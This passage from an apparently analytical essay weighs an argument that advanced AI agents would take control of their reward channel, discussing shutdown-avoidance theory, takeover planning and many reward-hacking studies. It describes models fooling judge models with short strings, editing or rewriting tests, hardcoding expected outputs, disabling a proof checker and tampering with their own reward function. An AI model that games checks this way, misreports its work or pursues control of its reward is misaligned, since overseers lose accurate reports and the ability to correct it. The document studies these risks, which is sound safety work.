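The refutation doesn't provide a fast planner either. Fortnow notes that the algorithm brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Planning under partial observation is at least as general as the travelling salesman problem. The algorithm also has no practical effect on 3-SAT itself. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is far more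 than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat the method that practical solvers already use.

P versus NP is still open, and Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle it soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). But complexity theory gained a major hardness result in November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Researchers had regarded the conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

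The refutation removes a numerical bound, but the basic case for hardness still holds. That case concerns the worst inputs, so it always gave little assurance about a particular agent in a particular world. For example, if P = NP, a computer could efficiently find any mathematical proof that isn't too long. AI now finds proofs of major theorems although nobody has shown that P = NP, and Fortnow admits that he failed to foresee this. He writes that, apart from codebreaking, we are running out of real-world problems that still need P = NP. Hardness gives good reason to doubt that any agent finds the best policy in every environment, but an agent might still find a takeover policy in this one.

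### The best policy an agent knows of

Theorists often use optimal policies as a stand-in for very capable agents because optimal policies are easier to reason about. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Alex Turner later argued that trained agents need not pursue reward.

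The proof works by swapping rewards between outcomes. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, "off", B or C, and stays there forever. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. "Off" has the highest reward in only two of them, so in the other four the optimal policy avoids it. More generally, swapping the rewards of "off" and another state turns a reward function that favours "off" into one that favours staying on. With more alternatives to "off", a smaller share of the possible assignments favours shutdown.

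Turner and colleagues accept that most real tasks are partially observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They still expect their main conclusions to carry over, and the toy example suggests how they might. An agent with limited computation can only pick the policy it estimates to be best among those it knows. If it hasn't discovered how to reach C, it chooses between "off" and B, and three of the six assignments favour each. If it knows how to reach nine alternatives to "off", nine-tenths of the possible assignments favour avoiding shutdown. The tendency to avoid shutdown therefore grows with the number of alternatives the agent can find, even if it doesn't find them all.

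This statement is about reward functions as a group, and designers don't choose them at random. It also doesn't establish whether an agent will find any particular policy, such as one that defeats human resistance.

### Relative efficiency

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a page from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses efficiency as a standard that a real agent could meet. An efficient agent never makes a mistake that an observer can predict, so if the observer can find a plan worth v by the agent's own goal, the agent's policy is worth at least v. An agent that is efficient relative to people can use any tactic a person can think of and anticipate any tactic a person has thought of.

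The following made-up figures show what this implies in the box-and-camera example.

| Plan | Expected average reward | Intervenes? | Who can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the world, as the designers intended | 0.70 | No | People and the agent |
| Cover the camera and hope nobody notices | 0.05 | Yes | People and the agent |
| Quietly gain control of the site, then cover the camera | 0.90 | Yes | People and the agent |
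| Do the same by a method unknown to people | 0.97 | Yes | The agent only |
| The best policy there is | 0.99 | Yes | Nobody |

An agent that is efficient relative to people will get at least 0.90, so it won't settle for the 0.70 that comes from doing its job. It misses the policy worth 0.99, so it isn't globally optimal. The argument that a capable agent would intervene can therefore hold even if the agent isn't globally optimal.

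However, efficiency only sets a minimum for the value of the agent's policy. It doesn't determine what kind of policy it is. If the agent discovered a way of improving the world that raised the number on the box to 0.93, it could meet that minimum without touching the camera. Let H be the most that any policy can earn without intervening, and let v be the value of the best intervening plan that people can find. Efficiency guarantees intervention only if v is greater than H, so the argument needs this as another premise.

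It is hard to be sure of H because the agent may think of honest plans that people have missed. Arbital calls this cognitive uncontainability, meaning that people can't search through everything a more capable agent might do. Cohen's example makes H easier to accept, since a well-guarded camera yields a reward of nearly 1, while an honest agent can earn only as much as the state of the world allows. The agent has much less to gain from controlling its reward in a task where honest work already earns 0.99.

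The inference also fails if people can't find a good intervening plan. Without the plan worth 0.90, the best plan people know of is to do the job for 0.70. Efficiency then guarantees only that the agent gets at least 0.70, and an honest agent meets that standard. The plan worth 0.97 may still exist, and the agent may find it, but its efficiency relative to people gives no reason to expect this.

So relative efficiency supports the argument best when the intervention is small. Any programmer can think of editing a test file to make a program pass, so an efficient agent that wants the reward will do it if that gets it more reward. But no one is known to have a reliable plan for keeping control of a reward channel against the opposition of all of humanity. Cohen's fifth assumption suggests that such a policy probably exists, but that doesn't mean any human or machine can find it.

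There are also problems on which greater ability brings no advantage. Arbital gives the example of a landscape with one inaccessible peak in the middle of a flat valley. Guessing a long random password is like this, because a wrong guess gives no hint of the right one. More optimisation power will help very little if taking control of reward provision resembles guessing a password, but it should keep helping if the problem resembles chess, where a slightly better plan brings a slightly better position.

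An agent may also be efficient in some areas and not in others. A reader notes in a comment on the Arbital page that many of the difficulties in AI safety arise at intermediate levels of ability, where a system is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Such a system might write flawless attack software but misjudge how its operators will react to an odd log entry. People could predict that mistake, and a takeover plan that needs many skills can fail because the system is weak in one of them.

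### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

People can have grounds for predicting that the agent will succeed even if they can't find its plan, as chess shows. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Anyone who could always predict where the chess program Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Yet the more confident we are of a program's strength, the more confident we are that it will win, even as we become less sure of its next move.

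The principle is about what someone can predict during the game. A reader's comment on that page objects that a person could predict every move by working through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, which is true if they have unlimited time.

Someone who doubts that an AI could take control of its reward may reasonably ask how it would do so. By Vinge's principle, the lack of a detailed answer is only weak evidence that it couldn't, since people could also prepare for a plan they could easily describe. But the principle doesn't justify confidence that the agent will win. In chess, that confidence comes from known rules and a long record of games. There is no comparable record of very capable agents fighting people for control of infrastructure. Predicting that the agent will win also requires knowing its goal, since a chess program built to prioritize beautiful positions over checkmate might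 lose.

### Beating a particular opponent

To defeat the people who resist it, an agent needs only one policy that works against them. That policy doesn't have to be the best one, and the agent can still make predictable mistakes.

A simple game shows the difference. Two players take turns removing one, two or three coins from a pile of 20, and whoever takes the last coin wins. The player who moves first loses against a perfect opponent, who always leaves a multiple of four. But if the opponent makes one mistake, the first player can start leaving multiples of four and win, so the first player has a good chance against an ordinary person.

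Cohen's sixth assumption applies only "if winning is possible", and the coin game shows that this phrase has two meanings. It could mean that the agent can win against the best possible resistance, or against the resistance people will actually put up. The second condition is easier to meet, and it is enough for a catastrophe. But people can make it harder to meet by improving their play. In noughts and crosses, an ordinary person can learn to play perfectly, and then no opponent can win, however intelligent.

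Efficiency is also neither necessary nor sufficient for winning. A fast agent with many copies might make mistakes that any expert could predict and still win on speed. An agent that is efficient relative to people might lose because no one can find a winning plan.

### Whether the sixth assumption is circular

Cohen defines a sufficiently advanced agent as one that could take over the world. Such an agent can obviously win the contest for control, so his sixth assumption adds almost nothing to the definition. Cohen more or less agrees, since he takes the assumption to mean only that the concept of such an agent is coherent.

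Cohen's definition lets him ask what an agent this strong would do, while leaving open whether anyone will build one. Defining the agent this way is not a fallacy. An acid strong enough to dissolve glass can't be kept in a glass bottle. This is true by definition, but it is still useful to know when choosing a bottle, and it doesn't tell us whether anyone will ever make such an acid.

The circularity matters more when he turns the argument into a probability. In his estimate, any doubt that such agents will be built belongs under the chance that fewer than ten groups ever run them carelessly. He gives this 3%, and the figure also has to cover the possibility that progress stops soon after human-level AI. Most of the empirical doubt about a takeover therefore has to fit into those three percentage points. Since Cohen simply adds up the routes to survival, it is easy to see the effect of a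 different view. Someone who put the figure at 20% and kept all his others would get a 22% chance of catastrophe instead of 39%. (Cohen sets no deadline for the arrival of such agents, which makes a low figure easier to defend.)

The assumption becomes falsifiable if we measure an agent's ability on something other than taking over the world. The claim would then be that above some level of ability, which developers can reach in practice, an agent that wants control of its reward will usually defeat the people who try to stop it. This would be false if the benefits of better planning levelled off too early, if people's defences improved as fast as the agents did, or if skill made little difference to the outcome, as in guessing a password.

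The Legg-Hutter score is a poor choice for the independent measure. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 2^(−1,000), so failing completely in that environment alone would barely lower an agent's score. Tasks that share features with the contest, such as finding weaknesses in a guarded computer system while defenders look for the intruder, would be more informative. If stronger agents succeed at more of these tasks even as the defenders get better tools, the restated assumption becomes more plausible. If their success levels off, there may be no such threshold within reach.

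## How search arrives at a policy that intervenes in reward

A policy that would give an agent control of its reward makes no difference until the agent finds it. An agent can search by trial and error, trying actions and doing more of whatever brings the most reward. It can also search by planning, using a model of its environment to predict how much reward a course of action would bring before taking it. A planner can easily find some exploits that trial and error would almost never find.

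### Trial and planning

Suppose an exploit turns up by chance in a share p of an agent's attempts. The chance that it turns up at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million and n is 76,800, a realistic number of answers for a language model to produce in a short training run, the chance is about 7%. An even chance takes about 690,000 attempts.

Exploits become rare when they require several exact steps. If an agent has to get 20 binary choices right and chooses at random, each attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 2^20, so it needs about a million attempts on average. Theorists call this kind of problem a combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses it to show that the number of attempts an agent needs can double with every extra step if the agent doesn't adapt its exploration to what it has seen.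 *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) describes a more complicated lock with 20 levels, where random exploration has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the reward.

A planner with a correct model of the lock can open it on the first attempt. It works backwards from the last step, checking which of the two choices at each step leads to the lock opening, which takes 40 checks in total. The calculation is this easy because the planner has no uncertainty about how the lock works. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines planning as the case where the agent receives the full model of the environment as input. The lock also involves far fewer possible situations than a plan that involves people and computer networks.

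An agent can also use what it has learned to guide its trials. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) points out that the usual method of adding random actions keeps repeating actions that have already turned out badly. An agent that is optimistic about whatever it hasn't tried can learn much faster. The 20-step lock takes a million attempts only if the agent learns nothing until the end. If it can tell immediately that it has made a wrong choice, it wastes at most one attempt per step and opens the lock within 21 attempts.

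Ways of intervening in reward range from very easy to very hard to find by trial and error. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, an agent moves around a small grid where one tile lets it replace every reward it perceives with an enormous number. An agent that wanders at random will probably step on the tile before long. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves in sequence. An agent could use this bug to set its own score. Pressing buttons at random would be hopeless, but someone who knew exactly how the game worked could derive the sequence.

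Everitt and colleagues conclude that an advanced agent could in principle find such exploits, because people can see how they lead to reward and nothing prevents a learning system from doing the same. How likely the agent is to find them depends on how it searches and what it already knows.

### Which exploits training finds

When developers can't check an answer with a simple rule, they often have a second language model judge it against a reference answer. Some of these judges accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as the correct answer to a maths problem. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict before training which of a judge's mistakes a model would learn to exploit.

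A small model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on maths problems with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. At each step the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, or 256 in all. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and training made the model more likely to give answers that scored above the average for their group of eight.

Training can strengthen an exploit only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. The researchers therefore multiplied the two rates to get what they call exposure:

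exposure = 256 × (share of the starting model's answers that use the exploit) × (share of problems on which the judge accepts it)

This is the expected number of rewarded uses of an exploit per step at the start of training. The measurements cover 14 kinds of exploit, nearly all of them short strings, such as a bare claim that the answer is correct or a fake system message.

Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 sampled answers contained any of these strings, so even a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. The researchers therefore planted them before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with exploits substituted for about a quarter of these. Each exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting models so that how often a model produced an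 exploit did not depend on how readily a judge accepted it.

The 36 main training runs used seven different judges. In 33 of the runs, the starting model had the planted exploits, and the other three were controls. An exploit counted as established once the share of wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs.

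| What the prediction used | Runs in which it identified the first exploit to take off |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| How often the judge accepts the exploit | 6 of 12 |
| How often the starting model produces it | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit to rise sharply in frequency was neither the one the model produced most often nor the one the judge accepted most often.

Exposure also predicted when an exploit would take off. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before takeoff, by which point each exploit had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs, which lasted 300 steps.

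A model without planted exploits was also trained against a judge that earlier work had shown to be exploitable. It produced only 5 of the strings in 76,800 answers and never learned to exploit the judge. The three control runs had the same outcome.

This result shows that the formula for the chance of at least one hit can be misleading. At the original model's rate of 19 in 174,760, a run of 76,800 answers is almost certain to include an exploit, and this run included five. But even if the judge accepted all five, five rewards over 300 steps gave the training very little to strengthen. When training adjusts a model's weights gradually, an exploit has to turn up repeatedly to be learned.

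An agent that remembers what it did may need to discover how to intervene in its reward only once. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five language models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to access the hidden solution. Two models never cheated. The other three often needed several games to discover how to get the solution, but once they had done it, they almost always did it again.

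### Why hard problems matter

In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, exploits spread only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight tries. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, some exploits had exposures as high as 9.4 and still did not spread. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, an exploit spread on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. The reverse did not happen in any pair.

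The explanation lies in how GRPO compares answers. If a share q of the eight answers in a group gets the reward, each rewarded answer pushes the model with a strength of

√(7 × (1 − q) ÷ (8 × q))

If only one answer in eight gets the reward, that answer pushes the model with a strength of about 2.5. If seven in eight get it, each pushes with a strength of about 0.35. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones, so an accepted exploit pushed the model about 2.6 times as hard on the hard problems.

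An exploit also has to do better than the model's other answers. One that fools the judge 40% of the time is an improvement if ordinary answers succeed 20% of the time, but training will suppress it if they succeed 65% of the time. So an agent that can already earn most of the reward honestly is less likely to drift into an exploit by trial, just as a planner has less to gain from one. (The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, which may account for some of the difference.)

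### How far the exposure result reaches

Lyu and colleagues tested their predictions in ten further runs. In six, they planted only two exploits, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of the two rates alone gave different predictions. The prediction from exposure was correct all six times. In the other four runs, a fixed rule rejected one exploit, as if the developers had patched it, and the prediction from exposure was correct three times. When the rule blocked the most exposed exploit, which had taken off first in an earlier run, a different one took off only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

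These results come from one small model that produced short strings for a few hundred steps, and the researchers had to plant the strings to see any exploitation. Fooling a judge is reward hacking, but it doesn't change the judge or its program. The experiment sheds light on how trial and error selects among exploits that are already easy to find, but not on how often a larger model would come up with a new one.

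Exposure also predicts the start of hacking less well if the training setup changes. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with built-in loopholes. A model that hacked more at the start could take longer to reach the point where half of its attempts were hacks. The timing depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and it varied between repeated runs of the same setup. More attempts per problem could lead to earlier hacking, as one would expect if a model has to find a rare exploit before training can strengthen it.

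One of their loopholes let a program pass by satisfying a few visible example tests. At first, most programs that passed only these tests were ordinary failed solutions, and few had the expected answers deliberately written in. Programs with written-in answers eventually came to dominate, probably because a particular mistake helps on one problem, while writing in the expected answers works on many. Deng and colleagues built their simulator to capture how a method spreads from one problem to others, which its initial frequency doesn't measure.

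How soon training finds an exploit also depends on whether the exploit tends to accompany good work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training against judges with known biases. Hacking began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the bias. It began sooner when answers the bias favored were also more likely to do the task properly, because the model then came across the bias while improving at the task. An exploit unrelated to the task takes more exploration to find, and most ways of taking over a reward channel are probably of this kind.

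### Knowledge in place of trial

An agent that already knows part of an exploit needs far fewer attempts to find the rest. In the 20-choice lock, each choice it already knows halves the number of attempts.

| Choices already known | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes in 76,800 attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 5 | 1 in 32,768 | 2.3 | 90% |
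| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 75 | almost 100% |
| 15 | 1 in 32 | 2,400 | almost 100% |

If training needs a few hundred rewards to establish an exploit, as in the experiment with the judges, an agent would have to know roughly 12 of the 20 choices already before it could find the rest by trial and error.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how little knowledge a model can need to intervene in its reward. In an arithmetic game, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another that contains the test, and it can edit both. It gets its reward if the test passes. The researchers separately check whether the arithmetic is right, but the model never sees the result.

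With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat, so trial and error was sometimes enough. The researchers then added a step before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Because the researchers kept every example that passed the test, which is common practice, about 1.2% of the examples (fewer than 200) were cheats.

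After this preparation, which included examples of cheating, several models that had previously stayed honest began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96% of problems. In a repeat of the training without those examples, its cheating stayed near zero throughout, which makes it fairly clear that the examples were responsible.

The examples also seem to have influenced which exploit the models used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test so that it would pass anything, which is a small intervention in reward provision. A smaller model that had learned to cheat by trial alone left the test unchanged and changed the target number to one it could reach. This comparison involves only two models, which also differed in size.

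A model given examples of an exploit won't necessarily use it. Llama 3.1 8B was given the same examples and hardly ever cheated. Khalifa and colleagues gave three smaller models 2,000 examples each and varied the share that were cheats. The models started cheating later when that share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic deliberately taught models about exploits for coding tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that Anthropic either gave the model hints about the exploits in its instructions or trained it beforehand on synthetic documents that described them. One exploit makes the test program quit early and report success. Another returns an object that counts as equal to any correct answer. After reinforcement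 learning on coding tasks, models that had learned to use such exploits also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

Since the researchers had told the models about the exploits, the study is much better evidence of what happens after a model discovers an exploit than of how likely it is to discover one. The same caution applies to other experiments that put hints in the instructions, including those in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026).

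Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the procedure with four open models. When given hints, all four learned to cheat in most of the training setups, although their instructions told them not to. When their knowledge of the exploits came only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not. The documents had taught the models about the exploits but mostly had not made them more likely to cheat before reinforcement learning. A model can evidently know about an exploit and still try it too rarely for training to reinforce it.

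By contrast, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that knowledge from documents followed by reinforcement learning led all four open models they trained to cheat. They also found that some models picked up the exploits from a cheating model's code or plans. An agent that works alongside others may therefore not need to discover an exploit itself.

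Most language models start with some relevant knowledge, because their training data includes documentation for testing software and probably many discussions of how to get around tests. So the million blind attempts are the wrong comparison for a well-known exploit, though they are a better guide for one that depends on details of a company's private systems, at least until the agent can inspect those systems.

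### When ability leads to discovery

An agent that searches by trial may settle on an inferior exploit and never reach the best one. One of the runs with two planted exploits in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues shows how this happens:

| Exploit | Share of starting answers | Judge accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming that advanced methods were used and the answer is correct | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 |
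| Claiming that theorems prove the answer correct | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 |

The exploit with a 61% acceptance rate became common first. In three of four similar runs, an exploit that the judge accepted more often later replaced it. In this run, however, the model had stopped producing that second exploit by then, so it never reached the higher reward. More training of the same kind would not have helped, because training can't strengthen an answer the model no longer produces.

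A planner could have compared the two exploits without trying either, but only if it knew how the judge would react. Planning is only as good as the model behind it, and small errors add up over a long plan. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, the agent predicts each step correctly with the same probability, and one wrong prediction ruins the plan. (I.e., the errors are independent and the agent can't correct them along the way.)

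| Chance of predicting each step correctly | Chance that the whole plan works |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Greater ability could make the most difference here. An improvement from 90% to 99% per step makes the whole plan nearly seven times as likely to work, though it looks modest in a test of single predictions. An agent that can check its progress and revise the plan will do better than these figures, provided its mistakes are reversible and don't alert anyone.

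A planner can also use an experiment to settle one question and work out the rest by reasoning, as the agent in Cohen's box-and-camera example does with its sheet of paper. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a similar experiment with a keyboard that determines the reward.

Greater ability makes an agent likely to discover an exploit that is short, that it already mostly knows, or that gives useful feedback on partial success. Editing a test file meets all these conditions. Lasting control of a reward channel against human opposition meets none of them very well. It takes many steps and gives its full reward only at the end, and a failed attempt may get the agent shut down. An agent can't make a million attempts at it, and if it never succeeds, training has no success to reinforce.

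Training could still reward the component skills separately. Finding weaknesses in software, persuading people and managing long projects are all useful for ordinary work, so an agent could become good at each without ever trying to take control of its reward. It would then have to combine them by planning, using an accurate model of the people and machines involved. When the policy is a takeover, the argument's claim that a strong optimiser finds it depends mainly on this ability to plan with an accurate model. More computation won't make up for the agent's model leaving out how the reward reaches it.

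## Whether more capable models intervene more often

If greater optimisation power helps an agent find ways to control its reward, more capable models might do so more often. Researchers have measured reward hacking in dozens of models, but the results are mixed, partly because the studies measure different things. A model may be able to find an exploit but not use it. In many of the exploits that models do use, they game a fixed score without intervening in the provision of reward.

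On a task where an exploit exists, the rate of intervention is a product:

rate of intervention = (chance of finding an exploit) × (chance of using it once found) × (share of used exploits that act on the reward process)

Some made-up figures for the first two factors show how a comparison between models can mislead:

| Model | Finds an exploit | Uses it once found | Observed exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
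| Weaker model | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Stronger model with the same motive | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Stronger model trained not to cheat | 80% | 5% | 4% |

Cohen's argument compares the first two rows, where the motive stays the same and only the ability grows. Tests of released models often compare the first row with the third, because developers change the training along with the ability. Whether a stronger model has a higher or lower exploit rate is therefore only weak evidence for or against the argument.

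### Finding an exploit and using it

Very small models may fail at the first step, understanding how the evaluator differs from the intended task. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probed models for this understanding and separately measured how often they hacked. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended training with an understanding score of 0.10 out of 1 and a hack rate of 8%. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from three families, had understanding scores between 0.60 and 0.65.

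The instruction-tuned versions of these larger models scored higher still, between 0.68 and 0.82. But the researchers found that safety behaviour could partly prevent models from using this understanding to hack. The same tuning can apparently make a model better at describing an exploit and less likely to carry it out. The size threshold comes from a single environment, and every frontier model is far above it.

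More capable systems do find exploits their designers missed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new first-hand accounts, from the work of over 100 researchers. In one, an agent playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game to feign success. The collection also includes welcome surprises, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked so wrong that some experts suspected an operator's error. Dharna and colleagues argue that today's large general-purpose models can make unwelcome surprises worse. However, they selected cases that were surprising, so the collection can't show how often exploits happen or whether they are becoming more common.

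Agents can also differ in whether they use an exploit that is available to all of them. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must match telephone-company records that belong to the same customer. In one run, the agent did this from the records it was given. In another, it found the hidden answers in a public repository, downloaded them and converted them to the required format. Both runs received full reward.

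### Smaller gaps in stronger models

The clearest result against a rising trend comes from Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, the smallest needing about 1,500 lines of code and the largest, an operating system kernel, about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the first set as often as it likes, and these tests check one feature at a time. The second set is hidden and checks the same features in combination. The measure of reward hacking is

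gap = (pass rate on visible tests) − (pass rate on hidden tests)

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, had smaller gaps on average, but even the strongest models had some gap.

This trend may show mainly that stronger models write better software. If every model passes about 100% of the visible tests, the gap is the share of hidden tests that it fails. A model that passes 60% of the hidden tests has a gap of 40 points, and one that passes 80% has a gap of 20, whether or not either tried to cheat. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. A more typical failure was a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but not together.

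In one clear exploit, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Instead, it worked out the correct outputs for the visible test programs in advance and stored them in a table of 2,900 lines. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure favoured the candidate that did best on the visible tests, so it selected the table.

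The amount of search is arguably a better measure of optimisation power than an exam score, because it can vary while the model stays the same. Zhao and colleagues found that more search didn't reliably close the gap, and that the worst gaps often grew. These figures mix exploits with honest failures, but the compiler example shows how stronger selection for a score can discard honest work in favour of an exploit.

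Longer tasks also had larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. If developers use stronger models for longer projects, the gaps they see in practice may not shrink.

### Training and ability in the DeepSeek comparison

A direct count of exploits avoids some of the problems with the gap. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as searching system logs and speeding up a program. Every task had an honest solution, and none had planted exploits. Thaman used fixed rules to search the record of each run for signs of exploitation. A manual check found real exploits in 47 of 50 flagged runs and in none of 50 unflagged runs.

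The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3 was then trained mainly on worked examples, while R1-Zero was trained directly with reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families of tasks.

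The two models solved similar shares of the tasks, 77.8% and 81.2%, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain a rate 23 times as high. This points to the later training, but reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. V3 was trained on worked examples that R1-Zero never received, and these may have taught it to avoid shortcuts. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational.

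Results for some of the other models make the same point:

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 have the highest success rates on the tasks and are almost equal, but one never used an exploit on the standard versions, while the other did in more than a tenth of runs. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploitation is about 0.26, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. All 13 date from 2025 or earlier.

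Some newer models of similar ability also cheat at different rates. In the text games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, where researchers did plant exploits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 won 58% and 57% of the games they played honestly. Sonnet cheated at least once in 9.5% of three-game sessions and GLM in 25.9%. A model's use of one exploit also poorly predicted its use of another. GPT-5.4 never opened the file containing the solution, but it exploited a programming bug in 28% of the sessions that had one.

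The effect of training is easier to see by following a single model. Khalifa and colleagues, whose arithmetic game let models edit their own test, also tested the trained models on a separate set of programming problems. For Qwen3-8B, the rate of exploit-like solutions on these problems was 3% after fine-tuning on examples and 17% after reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game. The model's size and initial training didn't change, so they can't explain the increase.

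### Harder tasks

Task difficulty affects cheating more consistently than model ability does. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks by adding data, decoys and tighter limits, while leaving the same exploits available. The median number of tool calls in a successful honest solution rose from 12 to 23. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including the two that had never cheated on the standard versions, although the increases for those two are too small to be significant on their own. Most models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also cheated more as the games got harder.

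Greater ability makes exploits easier to find and carry out, but it also makes honest work more rewarding, which leaves an agent less to gain from an exploit. On a fixed set of tasks, the second effect can be larger, so a stronger model can cheat less even if its motives are the same. But people give stronger models harder tasks, where honest success is again uncertain.

### Acting on the reward process

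In one of Thaman's examples, o3 had to extract certain records from a large log. It noticed a file of precomputed answers that the instructions hadn't mentioned and copied them, using two tool calls instead of the roughly eight the honest method takes. This was cheating, but o3 did not change how the task was graded.

Thaman puts changes to the evaluation itself, such as editing a scoring script, in a separate category called tampering. One model reasoned that changing the number of repetitions in a speed test would improve the reported result without making the program much faster. Tampering was one of the two main kinds of exploit for o1, o3, o4-mini and R1-Zero, which had all had extensive reinforcement learning, but not for any of the other nine models. Across all the models, however, the most common exploits were skipping or faking steps (31% of exploits) and reading leaked information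 (24%).

A case from Zheng and colleagues comes closer to what Cohen's argument describes. An agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It submitted code that switched off part of the checker and then gave an invalid proof. The evaluation ran on a separate, isolated system, but it rebuilt the project from the agent's files, including the setting that disabled the check. The agent therefore received full reward. It had changed what its reward measured, but only for that task.

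Their collection contains 419 exploit episodes of all kinds. In 110 of them, the agent entered through one weakness and got its reward through another. In the most common combination, with 24 cases, the agent started with control over something the evaluation relied on and ended with a reward from a source the evaluation shouldn't have relied on. Agents usually started with legitimate work, and the median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through the run.

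*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training language models on milder forms of gaming would lead them to rewrite their own reward. The researchers trained the models in a series of environments that were increasingly open to gaming, then gave them access to their own reward function, which nothing in the training had taught them to change. The models tampered with it in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%.

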